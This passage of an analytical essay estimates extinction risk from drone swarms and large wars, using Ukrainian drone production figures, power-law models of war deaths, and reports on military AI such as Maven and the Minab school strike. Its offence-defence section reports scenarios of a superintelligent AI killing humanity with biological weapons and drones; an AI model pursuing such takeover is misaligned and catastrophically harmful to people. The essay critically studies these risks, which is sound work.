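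Turchin puts the chance of extinction by drone swarm at about 1%, but he gives no period or calculation, so the figure means little more than "unlikely". He thinks swarms are much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a world war. In such a war, nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, disease could reach remote places, and drones could hunt people who were scattered or lightly protected. He expects that humanity could survive if swarms alone killed nine people in ten, but other weapons might kill the survivors.

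All three together would be worse than any one alone. But the same people would probably survive all of them, since Turchin himself lists submarines and the most remote islands among the refuges from drones.

### The objection from cost and production

In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) use a threshold of one million deaths across several regions within a few years, which is much lower than extinction. They still doubt that drone swarms will reach it soon, and they worry more about AI's effect on nuclear weapons.

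Maas and colleagues base their cost comparison on an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. If a drone costs $100, half of the drones succeed and delivery doubles the total cost, an attacker could kill 100,000 people for $40 million. A Minuteman III missile with three nuclear warheads costs about $48.5 million, and estimates for one North Korean warhead range from $18 million to $53 million. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms might be somewhat less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction. A nuclear-armed state would gain little by switching to swarms, but a state that could not obtain uranium or plutonium might still find them worthwhile.

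Their argument about production relies on older figures. In 2019 the defence information company Janes expected the world to buy about 80,000 surveillance drones and 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Consumers bought around five million drones in 2020. The consumer figure also weakens Turchin's argument, because he used a projection of 67 million consumer sales in 2021.

In 2025, Ukraine's armed forces were due to obtain three million small attack drones for the war with Russia, according to Hubina (2025) in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*. That is 1,500 times the number of attack drones Janes had expected everyone to buy in ten years, although Janes was probably counting larger aircraft. Maas and colleagues had noted that a motivated state might greatly increase production.

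Their threshold now looks closer. If one drone in ten killed someone, killing a million people would take ten million drones, about as many as Ukraine expects to make this year. Drone production no longer rules out a catastrophe of that size, though an attacker would still have to get the drones within range of a million people. Extinction would require several thousand times as many drones.

### The arithmetic with figures from Ukraine

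The basic calculation has three steps:

drones needed = people targeted ÷ share of drones that succeed

total cost = drones needed × cost per drone

years of production = drones needed ÷ yearly output

The best guide to the price is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot steers while watching live video from its camera in a headset. Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* gives a price of $300 to $400 and reports that yearly production rose from a few thousand in 2022 to about three million in 2025.

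Figures for Ukraine's drone production in 2026 vary. In June, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country would make about ten million drones of all kinds this year and could double that, according to Інше ТВ's *Україна виготовить 10 млн дронів протягом року і може подвоїти виробництво* (2026). UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that Yegor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, expects eight or nine million FPV drones alone. On 11 October the defence ministry announced that deliveries had grown almost 3.7-fold, which the headline of Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026) describes as a rise in production. Ten million a year is a reasonable round number, though a government at war has reasons to exaggerate.

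The success rate is the least certain input. Ukrainian officers told researchers that when they send 100 to 150 long-range drones at a well-defended site, about ten usually arrive, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Not every hit kills. TechRadar's *L'Ukraine veut produire jusqu'à 20 millions de drones* quotes a Ukrainian minister's claim of more than 800,000 verified drone hits in 2026 and about 167,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded, but warns that outsiders can hardly check these numbers. They imply about five hits per casualty, partly because many targets were vehicles and equipment. Civilians without jammers or trenches would be easier targets than soldiers, so the one-in-ten success rate used below is only an illustration.

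The table assumes 8.3 billion people, $350 per drone and ten million drones a year.

| Share of drones that kill someone | Drones needed | Total cost | Years of production |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3 billion | $2.9 trillion | 830 |
| One in two | 16.6 billion | $5.8 trillion | 1,660 |
| One in ten | 83 billion | $29 trillion | 8,300 |
| One in a hundred | 830 billion | $290 trillion | 83,000 |

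At one in ten, the cost is about 40 times the yearly American military budget that Shulman used in his estimate of future nuclear arsenals. Russia plans to make more than seven million FPV drones in 2026, according to a Ukrainian General Staff statement carried by RBC-Ukraine (2026). Even if those were added to Ukraine's ten million, making enough drones would take about 4,900 years.

Even 83 billion drones would be enough only if the swarm could track who was still alive. Suppose the attacker sent ten drones after each person, and each drone independently had a one in ten chance of killing. A person's chance of surviving all ten would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, which would leave 2.9 billion people alive. To leave only 5,000 survivors, the attacker would need about 136 drones per person, or 1.1 trillion in total. A swarm that could confirm each death and send its remaining drones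 after the living would need far fewer. In practice, each drone's chance of killing would fall as fewer people were left.

The attacker would also have to get the drones to distant targets. Ukraine's long-range drones have hit targets more than 1,500 kilometres from the front, but the ones Militarnyi describes cost $20,000 to $80,000 each. At $20,000 each, 83 billion drones would cost about $1,700 trillion. A larger aircraft could carry many small drones close to their targets and spread the cost of the long flight among them, but defenders could shoot it down with everything on board. If one carrier in ten got through and one in ten of its drones then killed someone, the overall success rate would be one in a hundred.

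### What an AI-run industry would have to change

A state that kept to Turchin's limit of $100 billion could spend about $12 per person targeted. If one drone in ten succeeded, that would allow $1.20 per drone.

| Input | Figure in 2026 | What the attacker would need | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 10 million | 8.3 billion, for ten years | 830-fold |
| Price | $350 | $1.20 | 290-fold |
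| Range of a cheap drone | Up to about 50 km on a long fibre-optic cable | 1,000 km | 20-fold |

A perfect success rate would make the changes in output and price ten times smaller, but no real weapon works every time.

In Turchin's cost model, making 8,300 times as many drones would cut the unit cost about thirteenfold, to $28. The whole swarm would then cost $2.3 trillion, and AI would have to cut that by a further factor of about 23. Better designs and unpaid robot labour could provide some of that reduction. But someone would still have to supply 83 billion sets of motors, batteries, cameras and chips, or ten sets for every person alive.

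Those parts can become more expensive as demand rises. Almost 89% of Ukrainian drone makers depend on Chinese components, according to Just Security. Fibre-optic cable lets a pilot steer a drone without interference from jammers. Kyiv Independent reports that a 50-kilometre spool now costs about $2,500, up from around $300, so the cable alone costs several times as much as an ordinary FPV drone. An AI that designed better drones would not remove such a shortage unless it also ran mines, chip plants and battery factories.

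Drone output could grow quickly if someone paid for it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* puts Ukrainian production at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least four million in 2025. If output doubled every year from ten million in 2026, it would reach about 82 billion a year in 2039. At 10% annual growth, it would not reach that level until after 2120. The long waits in the table assume that production never grows, so they cannot rule out extinction by 2100.

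The weight of material would not prevent it either. At 100 grams each, 83 billion drones would weigh 8.3 million tonnes, far less than the plastic the world makes in a year. But Ukraine's doublings began from almost nothing during a war for survival, so they are weak evidence that anyone would keep doubling output for thirteen more years, even with robot-built factories. Rivals would see such a programme growing and could prepare for it, which is also a problem for premise C.

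### Weapons that nobody has built

Much smaller drones would be easier to transport. Turchin cites a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that 50 billion poison-carrying drones could kill humanity and fit in a suitcase. At the weight Turchin gives, 200 micrograms each, they would weigh ten tonnes, so the suitcase claim is wrong. But a lorry could carry them, unlike 8.3 million tonnes of larger drones.

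*AI and Cheap Weapons*, an essay on how AI could spread dangerous arms, argues that insects prove that tiny flying machines are possible. It estimates that a standard shipping container could hold more than 20 million drones the size of bumblebees. Insects show that something so small can power itself, steer and find a target, but not that a factory could make an armed drone that small. Maas and colleagues doubt that micro-drones could do much more than reconnaissance with so little power, range and computing capacity.

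A machine that copied itself would need no factory. If one machine made one copy of itself each day and every copy did the same, there would be more than 83 billion of them after 37 days. This kind of growth is physically possible, since bacteria multiply in the same way. But each copy needs energy and the right raw materials, and growth stops when either runs out. Machines that run on sunlight, for example, cannot keep multiplying faster than the light they capture allows. Microbes have been copying themselves for more than three billion years without one species replacing all other life. That is modest reassurance at best, because only some of the possible designs have evolved, and none evolved for the purpose of killing everyone.

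Some biologists have warned about one such design, mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known life. Immune systems might fail to recognise them, and they might spread through plants and animals as well as people. *AI and Cheap Weapons* quotes a 2024 article in *Science* recommending that nobody create them unless compelling evidence shows they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Mirror bacteria would avoid the limits on drones because they would reproduce, but their effects remain untested.

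The same essay mentions antimatter bombs. A gram of antimatter meeting a gram of ordinary matter would release as much energy as 43,000 tonnes of TNT, nearly three times the Hiroshima bomb. Making the gram would take at least that much energy, about 50 gigawatt-hours, and laboratories have produced only minute traces of antimatter. Even if engineers learned to make and store enough for very compact bombs, an attacker would still have to reach everyone with them.

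A forecast that relies on unknown weapons is hard to refute because there is no specific design to test. If an engineer shows that one machine would run out of power, the forecaster can answer that a superintelligence would think of a better one. The absence of such a weapon today doesn't refute the forecast either, since the forecast is about the future. But an optimist can equally say that a superintelligence would invent a perfect defence. Both are assuming an unknown invention without offering evidence for it.

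Physicists and engineers could test a more specific claim, one that states where the weapon gets its energy, how fast it spreads and how it enters a sealed shelter. They could check whether a single weapon could have all of those properties. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, classes autonomous drones as an intermediate risk and weapons based on nanotechnology as a long-term one. He says his scores for each scenario's likelihood and severity rest on intuition. Unknown weapons deserve some probability, because scientists have failed to foresee many inventions, but a forecaster should report that guess separately from any estimate based on measured prices and production.

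### Does faster technology favour the attacker?

Whether defences would fail, as premise E requires, depends largely on the offence–defence balance.

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the balance between offense and defense rarely changes. According to *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a published reply, he was testing the idea that an AI could defeat humanity by inventing some overwhelming technology. One of his main pieces of evidence is a graph showing no clear long-run trend in the share of the world's population killed in conflicts over several centuries, although weapons improved enormously in that time. One possible reason is that states find it hard to keep new weapons secret, so the inventor of a powerful one should expect rivals to copy it and has a strong incentive to develop a defense against it.

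The reply agrees that people often use the idea of a balance too loosely, but gives several reasons why the graph is less reassuring than it looks. Deaths in war are a poor measure of the balance, which concerns how hard it is for one side to take something from another. When defence has the advantage, wars can drag on and kill more people, as the First World War did. The worst wars have also become deadlier for the world as a whole, although a commenter suggests this may be because modern wars involve more countries at once.

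The reply's argument about time is stronger. A temporary advantage is enough if the attacker uses it to destroy the other side. Stronger neighbours have conquered or wiped out many societies, and it did not help the victims that the conquerors' advantage later faded. All those defeats are compatible with a stable average over centuries.

According to the reply, an AI also might not need any defence against its own weapons. A human army that poisoned the air would poison its own people, but machines that did not breathe and no longer needed human workers could do it with little danger to themselves. Tabarrok's explanation depends on a link between attacking and defending, which would not hold for such an AI. This argument applies only to an AI acting for itself, and is no reason to expect human governments at war to use such weapons.

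*AI and Cheap Weapons* focuses more on the number of attackers. It predicts that AI will help people design cheap and highly lethal weapons, while the price of AI keeps falling. Unless governments act early, many small groups could then acquire means of mass destruction. The argument is strongest for weapons that are hard to make mainly because they require expertise. The essay accepts that free technical advice would not remove most of the cost where the main obstacle is material, as with enriching uranium. A swarm of 83 billion drones is closer to a nuclear arsenal than to a computer virus in this respect, because all its parts have to be manufactured.

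Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* that the same progress would help defenders. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which a superhuman AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and sends drones after the survivors. Buterin finds it inconsistent that people in the scenario have cured cancer and ageing by 2029 but have hardly improved their defences. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, filters and germ-killing lamps.

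He estimates that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warning of infection threefold, and stronger immune defences 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these would cut transmission eighteenfold, enough to stop any known airborne disease. The numbers are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that none of the measures overlap. He doesn't promise that everyone would survive, but he thinks a high chance of an attack even partially failing might deter a powerful AI, since it would already have much to lose.

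Buterin's defences work only if the AI does not control the forces that protect towns and countries, cannot hack all their defences at once, and does not persuade people that they don't need to defend themselves. He also concedes that defence becomes unrealistic when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He says little about drones, only that it is intuitively clearer how to defend against mosquito-sized drones than against disease, and that neither such drones nor mirror life could bring a sudden, complete victory.

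Buterin and *AI and Cheap Weapons* therefore disagree about who should have powerful AI. Buterin wants it to spread so that no single actor can overpower the rest, whereas the essay warns that each new user could be an attacker. Both dangers may be real, in which case wider access would make extinction by one dominant AI less likely and attacks by small groups more likely.

### Evidence that could decide between them

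The war in Ukraine shows how quickly the cost advantage can shift between attack and defence. Russia's Shahed attack drones cost up to $50,000, while a Patriot missile that can shoot one down costs more than $3 million, about 60 times as much. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone can do the same for about $2,500, a twentieth of the Shahed's price. But the Sting would cost seven times as much as a $350 FPV drone, so nets and jamming make more sense against those. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Ukrainian forces hang nets over supply roads, control drones through fibre-optic cables to avoid jamming, and rely more on AI when jammers cut the link to the pilot.

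These examples support Tabarrok's view that people find counters, and Just Security reports that the United States copied the Shahed within months. But they also support the reply's point about temporary advantages, because a counter can come too late to prevent the damage. In June 2025, Ukraine used 117 drones costing about $117,000 to damage or destroy more than 40 Russian aircraft, worth over $7 billion, at five airbases.

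The most useful measurement would therefore compare how long defenders take to counter a new weapon with how long an attacker needs to win with it. A three-month delay might be tolerable if conquest took three years but fatal if it took three days. Researchers could collect both times for many weapons, including ones that failed, and see whether AI shortens one more than the other. To test Buterin's argument, they would also need to track how far the leading AI is ahead of its nearest rivals and whether defenders can use those rival systems.

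Trials could test the drone threat directly. An attacking team could send unarmed swarms against ordinary towns as well as military bases, while another team tried to stop them with equipment that a town could afford. The share that got through would replace the invented figure of one in ten. Repeated trials would show whether the attacker's gains lasted once the defenders adapted.

An attacker trying to kill everyone would also lose the usual advantage of being able to choose easy targets. Russia cannot defend every refinery and depot, so Ukraine can look for the unprotected ones. An attacker seeking extinction would have to succeed against the hard targets too, and would fail if enough people survived anywhere. The most important trials for premise E would therefore be long ones at remote settlements and shelters, where the attackers could return repeatedly.

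## Reading the record of past wars

Premise D concerns whether anyone will fight a war large enough to threaten survivors in remote settlements. No war has come close to killing everyone, so there are no past cases to count. Analysts instead study how the sizes of smaller wars vary and extend the pattern to larger ones. This method gives a probability of roughly 1% that a war will kill everyone by 2100.

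### The wars in the database

Most of these studies use the Correlates of War database. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* explains that the database defines an interstate war as a series of sustained battles between the armed forces of two or more states, with at least 1,000 battle deaths. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset analysed the 95 such wars that began between 1823 and 2003. A new one started every 1.91 years on average. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000 in the smallest war to 16,634,907 in the Second World War.

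Most of the 95 wars in the database were small. *Great power conflict*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the median at 8,000 battle deaths and the mean at 334,000. Multiplying the mean by 95 gives a total of about 32 million battle deaths, and a single war accounts for more than half of them.

Clauset's figures count only battle deaths, which made up about a quarter of the roughly 66 million deaths in the Second World War. He also excludes civil wars, which are about three times as common as wars between states, because they have different causes and tend to be smaller. Coverage of the early decades is thin because, before 1920, the database counts a country as a state only if it had more than 500,000 people and diplomatic missions with both Britain and France. Only 23 countries, nearly all of them European, met that standard in 1816, and wars between other countries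 don't appear.

### Richardson's two patterns

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, found two patterns in the wars of 1820 to 1945. New wars broke out as if each year carried the same risk, whatever had happened in the years before, and the sizes of wars followed a power law. Clauset tested both claims with modern statistical methods and nearly sixty more years of data, and found the record consistent with both. The power law fits only wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, which are 51 of the 95 wars in the data.

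To show how strange such a distribution is, Clauset imagines that Americans' heights followed a power law but kept their real average of about 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone measuring people in random order could go a long time before meeting a giant, who would then greatly change the average.

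The formula for wars above the threshold is

P(X ≥ x) = (x/xmin)^−(a−1)

The left side is the probability that a war causes at least x battle deaths, xmin is the threshold, and a is the exponent, which sets how quickly large wars become rare. Clauset's best estimate of a is 1.53, plus or minus 0.07. At 1.53, a war at least twice as large is 69% as likely, and one at least ten times as large is 30% as likely. These ratios are the same between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths as between one million and ten million. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* concludes that there is no fundamental statistical difference between rare, catastrophic wars and common, smaller ones. If that is right, the smaller wars provide information about the larger ones.

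The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a similar curve in his book *Only the Dead*. According to Ohio State University's Mershon Center, he explained the pattern by arguing that leaders hate to lose wars, so they keep taking steps that seem reasonable at the time but can add up to a catastrophe nobody intended. On this account, the world wars were ordinary wars, with no special kind of cause, in which leaders did not want to stop fighting.

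### Working the formula

For a war on the scale of the Second World War, x/xmin is 16,634,907/7,061, or about 2,356. Raising that to the power −0.53 gives 0.016, so about one qualifying war in 61 should be at least that large. The curve therefore predicts 0.8 such wars among the 51 in the record, and there was one.

Qualifying wars have started about once every 3.5 years. At that rate there would be about 21 between now and the end of 2100, and the chance that at least one matches the Second World War is 1 − (1 − 0.016)^21, or about 29%.

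Over a full century the same method gives 37%, while Clauset reports 43%. His figure is higher because he draws the size of each simulated war from the 95 recorded ones. Each simulated war therefore has a 1 in 95 chance of matching the Second World War, which gives 43% over a century of about 52 wars. Drawing from past wars can never produce one larger than the largest on record, so an estimate for extinction has to use the fitted curve.

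For extinction, x is 8.3 billion and x/xmin is about 1.18 million. Each qualifying war then has a 0.061% chance (about 1 in 1,650) of killing that many people, and the chance that at least one of 21 wars does so is 1.3%.

| Exponent | War as large as the Second World War, by 2100 | War with 8.3 billion battle deaths, by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (two errors below) | 65% | 8.6% |
| 1.46 (one error below) | 45% | 3.3% |
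| 1.53 (best estimate) | 29% | 1.3% |
| 1.60 (one error above) | 18% | 0.5% |
| 1.67 (two errors above) | 11% | 0.2% |

The figure for extinction varies sevenfold across exponents within one standard error of the best estimate, and almost fiftyfold across those within two. A small error in the exponent matters more the further someone extends the curve.

According to 80,000 Hours, Braumoeller's model gives any interstate war at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of causing extinction. That is close to the result from Clauset's curve, which is about 1 in 3,100 once the smaller wars are included. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both men fitted the same kind of curve to the same database.

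### Why 1.3% is not a forecast of extinction

The calculation is based on very few large wars. Clauset's curve implies that only about four of the 51 qualifying wars should have had more than a million battle deaths. Extinction would require about 500 times the battle deaths of the Second World War.

The formula also doesn't account for the size of the world's population. It makes a war with at least 16.6 billion battle deaths 69% as likely as one with at least 8.3 billion, so more than two-thirds of the 1.3% comes from impossible wars that would kill at least twice as many people as exist. Counting every such war as an extinction keeps the estimate at 1.3%. If an analyst instead cuts the curve off at the size of the population and rescales the rest, the chance of a war that kills even 99% of people falls to about 0.007%, and the chance of one that kills everyone is practically zero. An analyst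 can't determine from the historical data which method to use.

The data also don't show that the power law continues beyond the largest war on record. In 2009, Clauset and two co-authors found that a log-normal curve, in which very large events are rarer, also fits the sizes of wars plausibly. Suppose, as a made-up example, that wars follow Clauset's curve, but some limit on escalation starts to make them rarer at around a billion deaths. Multiplying the formula by exp(−x/1 billion) represents this limit. The change lowers the chance of a war as large as the Second World War by less than 2%, too little to detect in 95 wars, but it cuts the chance of extinction about 4,000-fold, to 0.0003%.

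There are reasons to expect some such limit. 80,000 Hours points out that the logistics of an extinction-level war would be enormously complex, and that leaders would have every incentive to stop before killing everyone. Braumoeller's explanation for escalation also weakens as a war nears extinction, because even a government that refuses to lose needs soldiers, food and something to win. The formula also leaves out how much harder it would be to reach the last survivors.

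The estimate counts only battle deaths, and including civilian deaths raises it. If one civilian died for every soldier, about 4.15 billion battle deaths would be enough for extinction, and the probability by 2100 would rise from 1.3% to 1.8%. At the Second World War's ratio of civilian to battle deaths, it would be 2.6%. Choosing a different curve changes the estimate much more than this correction does.

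The extrapolation is easier to justify for very large wars that leave most people alive. Nautilus reports that Clauset's median estimate of the wait for a war with a billion battle deaths was 1,339 years, assuming that the risk has not changed. The formula above gives about 1,320 years, or a chance of roughly 4% by 2100. Nautilus also gives a 5% chance of such a war within 400 years, but a constant yearly risk with a median of 1,339 years implies about 19%. The 5% figure probably reflects uncertainty about the curve rather than the chance that the war comes early.

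### Could the past be too reassuring?

Conversely, the wars in the database may be a poor guide to wars fought with modern weapons. Many were fought with cannons and horses, and no army of the 1860s could have killed everyone, however long it fought. The historian Ian Morris has guessed that the war-making capacity of Western nations, which combines the size of their forces with the range, power and speed of their weapons, grew fiftyfold between 1900 and 2000. Future weapons could raise it again, and AI might make wars escalate faster.

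If new technology made every war ten times as deadly, the formula's estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100 would rise from 1.3% to about 4%. Making every war fifty times as deadly would raise it to nearly 10%.

But the fiftyfold growth of the twentieth century had no clear effect on the record of wars. Clauset found the sizes of wars consistent with one unchanging distribution from 1823 to 2003, although population, trade, communications and the ways of fighting changed enormously. He calls this a profound mystery and raises the possibility that several changes cancelled each other out. For example, wars might have become rarer among European powers but more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. If so, the balance may not last. The absence of a trend is some evidence that deadlier weapons don't automatically make wars deadlier, but it comes from a period in which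 states fought only one war with nuclear weapons, and only one side had them.

### Has war declined since 1945?

The forecast also depends on whether large wars are still as likely as they used to be. Since 1945 there have been relatively few, a pattern often called the "long peace". Some scholars, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, see a real decline in violence. Others, including Braumoeller, think the risk may be much the same and the world has been lucky.

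Clauset defines a large war as one in the top quarter by size, with at least 26,625 battle deaths.

| Period | Large wars | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939, part of the period above | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The gap between large wars after 1939 is twice as long as before 1914, and almost five times as long as from 1914 to 1939. To see whether luck could explain this, Clauset kept the date each war began and repeatedly assigned the wars random sizes from the record. In 62% of these simulated histories, at least one stretch was as long and as peaceful as the one after 1939. In 11%, at least one was as violent as 1914 to 1939, so luck could have produced either pattern.

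Clauset's test would miss many real declines, however, because large wars are so rare. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) calculated that the peace would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years before it counted as a statistically significant trend. A true halving of the risk could go undetected for generations, though he thinks the test does rule out a dramatic fall.

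The record of wars between great powers, the states with global interests and the military strength to defend them, supports a similar conclusion. These wars have occurred about twice a century over the past 500 years. If that means a 2% risk each year, the past eighty years had about a 20% chance of passing without one. This is mild evidence that the risk has declined, since a lower risk would make such a long peace more likely.

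People who believe in the decline can also point to causes. 80,000 Hours lists nuclear deterrence, the growth of trade, international institutions, and the spread of democracy from under 10% of countries in 1945 to about half today. Democracies have almost never fought each other, but neither China nor Russia is a democracy, so the spread of democracy does little to explain peace among the great powers. Deterrence explains more of it, but might make wars between them far deadlier as well as rarer, so its effect on the total risk is unclear.

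Much of the remaining dispute is about units. Clauset counts deaths, while the economists Spagat and van Weezel, in *On the decline of war*, count battle deaths per 100,000 of world population, because they want to know how likely a random person is to die in a war. Their measure makes recent wars look smaller because the population has grown. A war with a million battle deaths killed one person in a thousand when the world had a billion people, but would kill one in 8,300 today.

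Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes that doubling the population of Canada would make a war in Yemen more violent. He also points out that population has grown so fast that this measure nearly always shows a decline. His objection is sound for studying what causes wars to grow. But the share of humanity killed is the right measure of an individual's risk, and it is also what matters for extinction. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, while Genghis Khan's conquests probably killed about 9.5%, though over two decades.

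The choice of statistical method also matters. A University of Oslo blog post analyses the same battle-death data as Clauset and reaches partly different conclusions. The database starts just after the Napoleonic Wars, in an unusually peaceful period for Europe, and its narrow definition of a state leaves out most of the rest of the world. It may therefore understate how much war there was in the early nineteenth century, which would make a real decline harder to see.

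### Stephen Clare's estimates

In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, the researcher Stephen Clare, writing as poppinfresh (2022), estimated the chance by 2100 of a serious, direct conflict between great powers at about 35%, of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10%, and of an extinction-level war at 0.1% to 1%. If the last two could only grow out of a great-power conflict, these estimates imply that such a conflict would have about a 29% chance of killing more people than the Second World War did and a 0.3% to 3% chance of killing everyone.

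Clare read the academic literature on war and spoke to about twenty experts, but he says he is not an expert himself. He started from the historical frequency of great-power wars and the power law for their size. He was unsure whether the risk had fallen since 1945, so he gave each view at least a 30% probability.

A later calculation of his shows how this works. Before taking account of the years since 1945, he gave a 65% probability to a constant risk of great-power war of 2% a year, and 35% to a durable peace in which the risk is 80% lower, or 0.4% a year. The chance of seventy-seven years without such a war is 21% under constant risk and 73% under durable peace. Because the long peace is 3.5 times as likely if the risk has fallen, taking it into account reverses his starting probabilities, to 35% for constant risk and 65% for durable peace. The chance of a great-power war over the next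 77 years is 79% under constant risk and 27% under durable peace. Weighting these by the revised probabilities gives 45%, somewhat above his earlier figure of 35%.

To estimate the risk of extinction, he took Braumoeller's odds of about 3 in 10,000 per war and doubled them to allow for civilian deaths. Under durable peace, he assumed that wars start 80% less often and are half as likely to escalate that far. The weighted result was about 1%. This estimate has all the weaknesses of the extrapolation behind it, because adjusting the number of wars is no evidence that the curve extends to a war that kills everyone.

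Clare has since become more doubtful about that step. In his profile for 80,000 Hours, he applies Braumoeller's odds to fifty wars over the next hundred years and gets 1.5%, which he says seems too high. He also estimates the danger from each kind of weapon. The organisation puts the direct risk of an existential catastrophe from nuclear weapons at around 0.01% over the next century, and he attributes perhaps half of that, or 0.005%, to major conflicts. This is 300 times smaller than the extrapolated figure, even though existential catastrophes include outcomes other than extinction. He guesses that the risk from biological weapons is similar or possibly higher.

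He puts the overall chance of an existential catastrophe caused directly by war in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%, a fortyfold range. He is more confident about the chance of a great-power war, which he estimates at about one in three by 2050. Past wars are better evidence of how often such conflicts begin than of whether one would kill everyone.

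## Testing whether military AI makes a catastrophic war more likely

No AI system advised the leaders who started the wars in the historical record, so that record cannot show whether AI will make wars more frequent or larger. Better evidence on premises C and D comes from the AI systems armed forces already use, the mistakes they have made with those systems, and experiments in which language models play national leaders.

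### What armed forces use in 2026

The American software company Palantir supplies the US military with the Maven Smart System, which combines satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence and suggests targets in order of priority. In earlier wars, staff could spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, Maven helped staff do much of that work in minutes before the American attack on Iran in February 2026. American forces then struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

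One of the targets was an elementary school in the city of Minab, where the strike killed around 120 children. The land had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as one. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished review told Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for civilians near targets, and nobody from those teams reviewed the school. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

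People made the final decisions about targets in Iran, and no public evidence shows that AI chose the school by itself. The Minab school strike is therefore weak evidence about weapons that attack on their own. It is stronger evidence that people check targets less carefully when software generates them quickly. A Ukrainian drone developer calls this a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026).

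Israel has used similar tools. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* recounts a 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported that Israeli forces used a program called Lavender to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, and other software to detect when those people had gone home.

Weapons that fire without a human decision for each shot are much older. Dozens of countries protect warships with guns that shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. Most attack drones in Ukraine, by contrast, still have a remote pilot.

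| Use | Example | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Maven in the war with Iran | Whether and when to strike each target |
| Missile defence | Automatic guns on warships | When to switch on the automatic mode |
| Attack drones | Small drones in Ukraine | Usually the whole flight, including the target |
| Intelligence and paperwork | Chatbots that summarise reports | Whether to believe the result and act on it |
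| Nuclear weapons | Possible use in warning and analysis | In seven states, by public pledge, whether to use the weapons |

The table's last row comes from a count in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which found that the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan have all said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. North Korea and Israel are not on the list.

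Governments adopt AI quickly when it helps them fight. But Maven's rapid adoption is weak evidence for premise C, because Maven does not endanger its owner's population and premise C is true only if somebody fields a weapon that does.

### An arms race or a competition in adoption

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, argues that US military spending on AI is too small to call an arms race. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, he said that AI makes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget. He sees a competition to adopt AI, won by whoever finds the best ways to use it. He compares it to the arrival of tanks and aircraft, when working out how to use the machines mattered more than having them first. He therefore disputes part of the usual assumption in extinction forecasts that rivals cannot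 hold back while others arm.

The obstacles that Maas and colleagues describe support his view. Armed forces often struggle to buy software from private companies because the two sides work differently. Early systems tend to break down outside the conditions their makers planned for, and a well-publicised accident can end a project. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom they quote, expected most military AI to go into logistics and training.

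However, the 1% figure probably understates the pressure. Private companies pay for most of the development of the leading AI models, and an army can copy a finished program at little cost. The figure also predates Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy of January 2026, a plan to make AI available to about three million military and civilian staff. The Pentagon is speeding up partly because it fears falling behind China.

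Scharre worries about an arms race in speed, in which each side automates more decisions because the other might. He recalls Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States should respond if its rivals' machines made faster but worse decisions. Scharre therefore disagrees with the arms-race account mostly about money. On either account, a government could hand decisions to AI before it trusts the AI to make them.

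### The "battlefield singularity"

Scharre uses the term "battlefield singularity" for a possible tipping point at which combat becomes too fast for people to control. Machines already fire on their own in the narrow area of missile defence. He imagines this autonomy spreading over several decades until thousands of drones on both sides find targets, attack and respond to one another along a whole front. Commanders could change the general plan but not intervene in each exchange.

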